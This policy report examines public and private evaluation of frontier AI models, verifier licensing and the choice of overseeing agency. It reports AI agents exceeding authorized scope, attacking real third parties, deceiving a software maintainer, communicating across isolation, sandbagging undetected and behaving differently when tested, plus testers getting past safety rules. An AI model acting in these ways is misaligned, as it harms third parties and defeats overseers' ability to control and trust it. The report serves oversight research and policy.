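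These reports are more useful for assessing competition with China than safety in the United States. CAISI's predecessor and the British institute used to publish more about American models, including joint pre-deployment evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

CAISI also develops tests with outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. The data company Scale AI tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale withheld the questions from developers because training on test questions tends to inflate models' scores.

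### What the British tests found

AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. In a cyber range, the model has to combine many such steps within a simulated network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that humans would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

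GPT-5.5 did about as well soon afterward. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 71.4 percent of expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's earlier figure was higher, probably because AISI used a somewhat different set of tasks, so the small gap between the models means little.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The results for Zero Energy followed on December 1. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

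| Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

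Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely, and even the improvement from three solutions to six could be partly luck. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, is better evidence of progress because the April version never solved it.

Zero Energy is harder than the other two because AISI didn't deliberately build a route through it. A model starts on one computer without login details and has to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network. The Astra models' consistent success is strong evidence that they can do this without human help, but weaker evidence that they could do it to a real company, because the range had no human defenders and AISI had switched off some Windows protections.

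Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A failed test establishes much less than a successful one. The April version of Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also found that the model kept improving up to the limit of its computing budget, and expected it to do better with a larger one. An inspector who certifies that a model can't do something therefore has to specify how much computing power and which tools it had.

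Establishing what a model will choose to do is harder still. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of a simulated exercise. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly.

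In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

Both findings could be accurate. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it counted completed attacks, which are more likely with a more skilled model. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often. Customers relying only on OpenAI's account would not have known this, which is a good reason to have a second evaluator.

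The main weakness of AISI's test is that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a simulation. OpenAI reports a related problem with Astra, which could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing when testers instructed it to do so. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that tests of whether models will misbehave are still at an early stage.

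Even a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use could pass by chance. If a tester runs a model 100 times and sees no attack, the true attack rate could still be 3 percent, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 runs without an attack. Over a million similar tasks, it would carry out about 30,000 attacks.

### Whether the tests changed anything

Few public changes by developers can be traced to these tests. Before AISI published its results, Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. The next version that AISI tested was better at hacking. No publicly known change to GPT-5.5 resulted from the British tests.

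OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring and checks before internal use for GPT-6 Astra. It attributes these measures to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face during a company evaluation in July, and to its later conclusion that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, but it doesn't report that AISI's findings led to them.

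Work on safeguards offers better, though indirect, evidence of influence. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one generation of a model's safety rules and several hours for the next, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, so it probably contributed to this improvement, but developers also had their own reasons to make the same repairs. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

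The tests have had a clearer effect on advice to potential victims. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, take old systems offline and treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A public evaluator can be useful in this way without any power over developers.

### The British institute's own incident

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. During a routine evaluation, AI agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found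 no evidence of real-world harm.

The two actions by Sol came from one run, so Mythos 5 must have acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules, and some agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools. Unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, they therefore did not have to escape from their test environment. AISI admits that it did not reconsider this access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The behavior began on July 25, three days before anyone noticed. Once the security team raised the alarm, AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines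 within an hour.

The instructions may also have been unclear. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people.

AISI responded much as a public body should. It published the incident, asked the research organization METR to review it, and scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. The router mistake in that test had no consequences outside the simulation, but it shows that careful testers keep making configuration errors.

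A government that requires developers to submit models should therefore set rules for its own testers. If the same thing happened at CAISI, state statutes would not require it to report the incident, because their reporting duties apply to developers. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices include strict limits on network access and tested ways of shutting agents down.

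### What a check at release misses

A model can do damage before it reaches any customer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it widely inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, while the company was monitoring its internal use. The institute considers tests before deployment necessary, but argues that control should depend more on gradual release, continuous monitoring and repeated authorization. Under the federal scheme's access window of up to 30 days before release, an inspector would arrive too late to observe much of a model's internal use.

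Products also change after release. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and by September 29 it had added "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Evaluators who tested the model in a chat window would learn little about how an agent behaves when it works unattended all day. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if users give it better tools or more computing time. An approval of the model's weights alone would not cover any of these changes.

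Public evaluators can also publish their findings after a model is released. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but published its findings on unsanctioned attacks on September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began. Governments may have had the results earlier, but customers deciding during those weeks whether to connect the model to their systems did not have them.

Problems in open-weight models are even harder to correct after release. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, and CAISI's assessment includes market data from July 17, so anyone could have downloaded the model for at least a month before the assessment appeared. An inspector can still give useful warning by testing the best closed models first. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders may therefore have about half a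 year to prepare before a dangerous skill found in a closed model becomes freely available.

### Comparisons with drugs and aircraft

Kevin Hassett compared his licensing proposal to drug approval. A drug company tests its product on progressively larger groups of people, and FDA staff examine the results before deciding whether the drug may be sold. The company also generally needs FDA clearance before testing a new drug on people at all. In this respect, the FDA is a better example for AI inspection than a check at release. The equivalent would be an inspector who reviews a developer's plans before the developer uses a powerful model internally.

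The comparison with drug approval fails because testers can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a trial measures a drug's side effects. An approved pill stays chemically the same, and its main dangers are to the people who take it. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, that suggests it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 people. A catastrophic misuse of AI might occur once in billions of conversations, which is too rare for any trial testers could run to rule out, and most of the victims might never have used the model.

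Government approval could also lag behind development. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would more than quadruple during a ten-month review, so a laboratory could have a far more capable model before officials had approved its last one.

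Aircraft certification handles change better. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets detailed safety standards and get further approval for major modifications. After a plane enters service, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type. A similar system for AI would require new tests after a major update and let officials withdraw a model.

But aircraft engineers know much better what to test than AI evaluators do. A wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a laboratory can apply that load and see whether the wing breaks. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a model's tendency to deceive its operators. Aviation regulators also drew on decades of accident investigations to develop their standards.

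The FAA's record also shows the risk of relying on a company's expertise. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the agency about the plane's flight-control software. An AI inspector with too few specialists would also be tempted to let developers check their own models.

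AP compares AI testing with car safety, where federal staff crash vehicles into walls and publish the results. This is closer to what CAISI could do now, because carmakers don't need the government's approval before selling each new model. But a product can behave differently during an official test. Volkswagen wrote software that recognized emissions tests and made its diesel cars run cleaner during them, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A public inspector could look for similar differences in AI models by examining how they behave in everyday use, but the government would have to read some of the public's conversations with them.

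## Third-party evaluation: what private auditors can and cannot establish

Private organizations can do much of a public inspector's work. Developers already invite some of them to test models and investigate incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would license others to judge the largest developers' safeguards. How much to trust their findings depends on what they checked, what they could access and who chose them.

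### Testing, auditing and verifying

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that, before each release, its staff will ask the new model 200 questions about dangerous viruses and hold it back if it answers more than 150 correctly. The latest model answers 140 correctly, and the developer releases it.

Suppose a company's safety framework requires staff to ask its model 200 questions and apply a cutoff to the score. An outside evaluator runs the model and finds that, with a search tool, it can help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed. A compliance auditor confirms from the company's records that staff asked all 200 questions and applied the cutoff, and reports that the company followed its framework. An independent verifier examines whether the test could have detected the danger. The verifier finds the framework inadequate, even though the company passed its audit,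 because the questions cover textbook knowledge and no laboratory work.

The evaluator has shown that the model can do something dangerous, but not whether the company's filters would stop a customer from using that ability. The auditor can be almost certain about what the company did, but does not assess whether 150 was a sensible cutoff. The verifier answers the most important question with the least certainty, because another competent verifier might judge the test good enough.

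Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the FRONTIER Act's verifiers judge whether a framework is adequate "when followed properly". A company could ignore an adequate framework, so very large developers would still need the yearly audit.

Private auditors already do something close to verification when a developer agrees to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models and agreed with the report's assessment. But Anthropic could have chosen not to invite a reviewer.

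### What a license would require

Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the House text, the plan must set out the applicant's benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will check that developers fix the problems it finds. It must also list any subcontractors and the qualifications of the people who would do the work. An IVO could hire a small group of virologists for one part of an assessment, for example, but would remain responsible for the result.

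The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. IVOs would report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licenses, though the Under Secretary could ignore their advice.

The Under Secretary would also have to find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models an IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend a safeguard but can't make a developer adopt it. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably ask only whether the plan is good enough to find serious weaknesses.

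An IVO would lose its license if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

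That last rule makes an IVO answerable for results as well as procedure, which should discourage lenient assessments. It also gives an IVO a reason to recommend every precaution it can think of, since a long list protects its license. The rule works only if someone discovers that the safeguards were inadequate, which may not happen before a disaster.

### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules. It wants the law to set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let licensed organizations compete to find better ways of checking compliance. The government would revoke the licenses of organizations whose work proved unreliable. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI companies, so it has no obvious financial reason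 to favor private verifiers. However, the bill it praises is based on its own model.

The argument about methods is partly persuasive. One IVO might rely on long automated tests, and another might interview engineers and examine how the company stores its model weights. If the interviews reveal a weakness that the tests missed, other IVOs can learn from them. But this comparison is possible only when two IVOs examine the same developer, and the bill only requires each very large developer to retain one.

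Private organizations can also pay specialists more than the civil service does, and some can raise money quickly. METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget, although METR may spend it over several years.

Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the bill in *What They're Saying*. In it, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says federal third-party evaluation would build capacity quickly and give outsiders some insight into how laboratories use their models internally. In the same collection, the auditing nonprofit AVERI asks that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which could keep Illinois' yearly audit in place while the first IVOs get started.

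Fathom wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, rather than having to wait until a catastrophe is imminent and the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order.

### The client's power to choose

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would choose and pay its own compliance auditor. The auditor would need only proven competence and experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models, not a license.

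A very large developer would also choose its own licensed IVO. The section on verification has no rule about payment, though presumably the developer would pay. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules could forbid a fee that depends on the result, but the bill expressly forbids such a fee only for the compliance auditor. This is odd, because an IVO has more room for judgment than the auditor does and could more easily disguise a favor.

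Even a fixed fee leaves a conflict of interest, because an unhappy client can hire someone else next year. An auditor who thinks only about money gains from leniency when

r × V > d × C,

where r is how much leniency raises the chance of keeping the client, V is the value of that client's future business, d is the chance that someone discovers the leniency, and C is what discovery would cost the auditor. Suppose the future business is worth $10 million and leniency raises the chance of keeping it by 30 percentage points. The expected gain is $3 million. If discovery would cost $40 million but has only a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $2 million, so leniency pays. If a regulator's spot checks raise the chance of discovery to 20 percent, the expected loss is $8 million and honesty pays better.

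Many auditors would be honest whatever their incentives. But developers choose their auditors, and may give more of the work to those with a reputation for leniency.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make the auditors more honest.

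The old system had safeguards much like those in the FRONTIER Act. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify one that filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

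The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants in a reformed system and left the others to choose and pay their auditors as before. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
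- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

For comparison, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, where 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

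Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Audit firms that worked in both systems reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement in reporting didn't come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The trial tested the whole package at once, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Spot checks deter little if auditors can still win clients with a reputation for leniency, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

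The most important difference between factory audits and AI audits is what the auditor measures. A second team can measure the same factory chimney two weeks later, just as it can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability or look again for the records behind a compliance audit. But no instrument measures whether a safeguard is adequate, and two honest independent verification organizations might disagree about it. The Gujarat audit reforms would therefore probably help evaluation and compliance audits more than verification.

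The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could cut off their electricity and punished the worst polluters most severely. A developer that receives a critical IVO report would usually face little more than bad publicity.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies choose their own evaluators and regulators rely on the results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Regulators used the ratings to decide what some investors could hold, so a top rating was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. A bank could show a security to several agencies and hire the one with the most favorable view. The federal commission that investigated the crisis reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's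 had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

The conflict of interest was only part of the cause. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the conflict did affect ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

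In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees up front, so that they would be paid even if a bank disliked their opinion. The FRONTIER Act's rule on compliance auditors' fees has a similar purpose, but neither measure stops a client from hiring a different agency or auditor next time.

Approval from an independent verification organization (IVO) would have less official force than a triple-A credit rating did, because a developer could release a model without it. If Congress later required approval before release, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient IVO.

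### Outside investigators at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI company this year was unpaid. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study what the agents had done. The investigators reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

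OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators spent six days there over three visits. The company invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Their persistence improved the evidence, but OpenAI could have refused any of their requests.

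OpenAI also set the scope. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the investigation excluded: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The team could therefore explain how the agents behaved and what seemed to motivate them. It could not do what an independent verifier would have to do, which is judge whether OpenAI had protected its systems adequately or would do so in the future.

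OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot verify this. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign that it was false.

The three investigators couldn't read all the material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A public inspector with the same deadline would have faced the same difficulty.

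METR's policy is not to accept payment for such work, although OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. But METR still depends on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their judgments while drafting and editing. Refusing payment therefore doesn't remove the pressure to keep a company happy. A legal right of access, such as the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, would address that pressure more directly.

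On July 28, the day before the first visit, METR had called for thorough outside investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

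A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* on the LessWrong forum blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, can demand records and publish its own conclusions whether or not the airline agrees. If companies won't offer such access, the commenter wants legislation to require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

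### Evaluators inside the companies, and their mistakes

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made the same promise. An embedded evaluator could watch how staff use a model for months before its release, which a short test can't show, and could notice if employees had quietly stopped doing a safety check. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can narrow the evaluator's access or end it. Much of what an evaluator learns might also never reach anyone else if they can't publish without permission or report to the government.

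Outside testers can also cause harm. Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking skills, misconfigured some of its tests, which let models reach real companies. Britain's AISI, a government body, had a similar failure this summer. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had attacked third parties.

Attackers stole one of METR's access keys to public AI models in March and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An IVO would be a more attractive target because it would hold unredacted details of a developer's defenses. California's SB 813 lists poor cybersecurity as a reason to end an IVO's designation, but the FRONTIER Act does not list it as grounds for revocation.

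### A small market with legal protection

Probably fewer than a dozen companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, so an IVO might have only one or two clients and could close if it lost one. This makes IVOs more likely to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat, where each team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If only two IVOs have licenses, the Under Secretary may also hesitate to revoke either license, because some developers would then have no one to assess them. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

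Critics also worry that a certificate could protect a negligent developer in court. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models an advantage in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act's section on verification gives developers no such protection, but it would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

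If an IVO carelessly approved weak safeguards and a model then caused a blackout that did $3 billion in damage but injured nobody, the owners of the damaged property could not recover anything from the IVO. The immunity might also cover an IVO whose badly configured test caused the blackout, because the loss would still relate to a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed.

Some protection is sensible, because an organization that earns a few million dollars a year could not pay a $3 billion claim and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without immunity, there might be no IVOs at all. But the protection goes further than necessary. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at several times its fee, so that a careless IVO would still lose money.

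The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its license and be prosecuted under the general law against false statements to the government. A careless IVO would have even less to fear from the courts, so the main deterrent has to be the threat of losing the license.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill would make developers and IVOs keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but its audit and verification rules do not expressly require developers to record safety decisions as they make them. If a manager waives a test in March and writes the explanation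 in September, an auditor might never learn the real reason. The Under Secretary could fix this in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

### Licensing the verifiers and checking their work

A hybrid system would use private specialists but have the government license them and check a sample of their work. The FRONTIER Act would create part of such a system by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, check whether a developer has made the recommended repairs, or respond to an incident or a major change to a model.

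| | Old system in Gujarat | Reformed system in Gujarat | Verification under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | Not specified, presumably the developer |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | A random 20 percent of readings | Whenever the Under Secretary orders one |
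| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None, but an inaccurate IVO can lose its license |

The bill's method of choosing a checker is closer to the old system than to the reformed one. The bill lets the Under Secretary order repeat checks, which is valuable, but doesn't require them, so a busy or sympathetic Under Secretary might never order any. It also doesn't require a different IVO to do the second assessment, and an IVO's check of its own work would prove very little.

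Congress could adopt more of the Gujarat design without creating a large inspectorate. The Under Secretary could randomly assign each developer an IVO with the right expertise and security arrangements. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the IVOs at a set rate. This levy would have a precedent in the bill, which already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

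CAISI could then repeat a random sample of each IVO's tests, which would take far fewer specialists than designing new ones. Random selection would also make it harder for officials to single out an IVO whose client they disliked.

Developers could reasonably object that an assigned IVO might be incompetent or might also work for a competitor, and that they could not dismiss it. Allowing them to ask the Under Secretary for a replacement, with published reasons, would deal with most such cases. Random assignment would offer less protection if there were only two or three licensed IVOs, since a developer could court all of them, but it would still stop a developer from rewarding a favorable report with another contract.

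Rerunning tests would not settle whether safeguards are adequate, so the Under Secretary could occasionally ask a second IVO to assess the same developer without seeing the first one's conclusions. If their risk estimates differed widely, the Under Secretary would know not to rely on either one alone.

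## How the choice of agency changes the standard and who answers for it

Even a system of private verifiers needs a public office to license them, read their reports and respond to any problems. At least six federal offices could do that job, and California, New York and Illinois have already chosen theirs. Congress could give two of the federal offices identical powers and still get different results, because their staff know about different dangers and take instructions from different people.

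### The federal candidates

The National Security Agency breaks into foreign computer networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, so it probably knows more about hacking than any other federal agency. It is part of the Pentagon, and a military officer runs it. Its director decides which models are covered frontier models, but Executive Order 14409 gives him no power to demand a model from its developer.

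The NSA also has an unusual interest in models that find software flaws, because such models are both a danger to the agency and something it would like to have. Spies can use an unpatched flaw to enter a foreign network, so the NSA has a reason to keep some flaws secret. It kept one in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Someone then stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 attackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

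The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does only defensive work. Its directives bind civilian federal agencies, not AI developers, and it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. According to the text on the White House website, the June order also calls for the agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and others get access to covered frontier models where appropriate, so it would be helping to spread the models it helps to assess.

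CAISI has a wider remit. NIST's web page under the center's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks it should focus on, and limits the evaluations it leads to unclassified ones. The page also names CAISI as industry's main contact in government, with the task of helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. CAISI has no legal power over any company.

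The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have the most power, including authority to write binding rules and license verifiers. But the office doesn't exist yet, and Commerce also runs a program to promote exports of American AI.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the Energy Department in charge of compulsory testing. The department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It is also an enthusiastic user of AI. In November 2025, Trump assigned it the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI.

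The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can already demand records from companies, which CAISI can't. If a developer falsely told customers that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, the FTC could sue. Suing a developer that had promised nothing would be harder. The FTC would have to show that the model was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh it. This is difficult to show for a disaster that may never happen. Trump has also enlisted the FTC in his campaign against state AI laws.

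| | Harm it looks for | Power over developers | Openness | Technical staff | Other interests in AI | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Cyberattacks | None under the June order | Mostly classified | Many hacking specialists | Uses AI and software flaws for spying | Defense secretary, president |
| CISA | Attacks on civilian networks | None under the June order | Publishes much of its advice | Network defenders, after large cuts | Helps spread AI tools for defense | Homeland security secretary, president |
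| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | None | Unclassified work, few recent reports | Small but highly regarded | Promotes American AI standards | NIST director, commerce secretary, White House |
| Under Secretary (proposed) | Catastrophic risks defined in the FRONTIER Act | Rules, licenses for verifiers | Public rules, redacted reports | None yet | Belongs to a department that promotes AI exports | Commerce secretary, president |
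| Energy Department | Nuclear risks; wider under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing, if that bill passes | Much weapons work is classified | Weapons scientists, computing experts | Uses AI for research | President |
| FTC | Deception and unfair practices | Can demand records and sue | Confidential investigations, public lawsuits | Mostly lawyers and economists | Chairman belongs to the Super Intelligence Force | Courts; the president appoints its members |

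The last entry on the FTC's interests matters because the Super Intelligence Force has its own goal. Trump tasked it with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

### CAISI's resources and its rivals

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. At an awards ceremony in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He renamed the institute that June, and the Commerce Department announced that it would stay within NIST.

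Congress has given the center $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A House bill would raise the annual budget to $20 million and put the center's role into law. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million.

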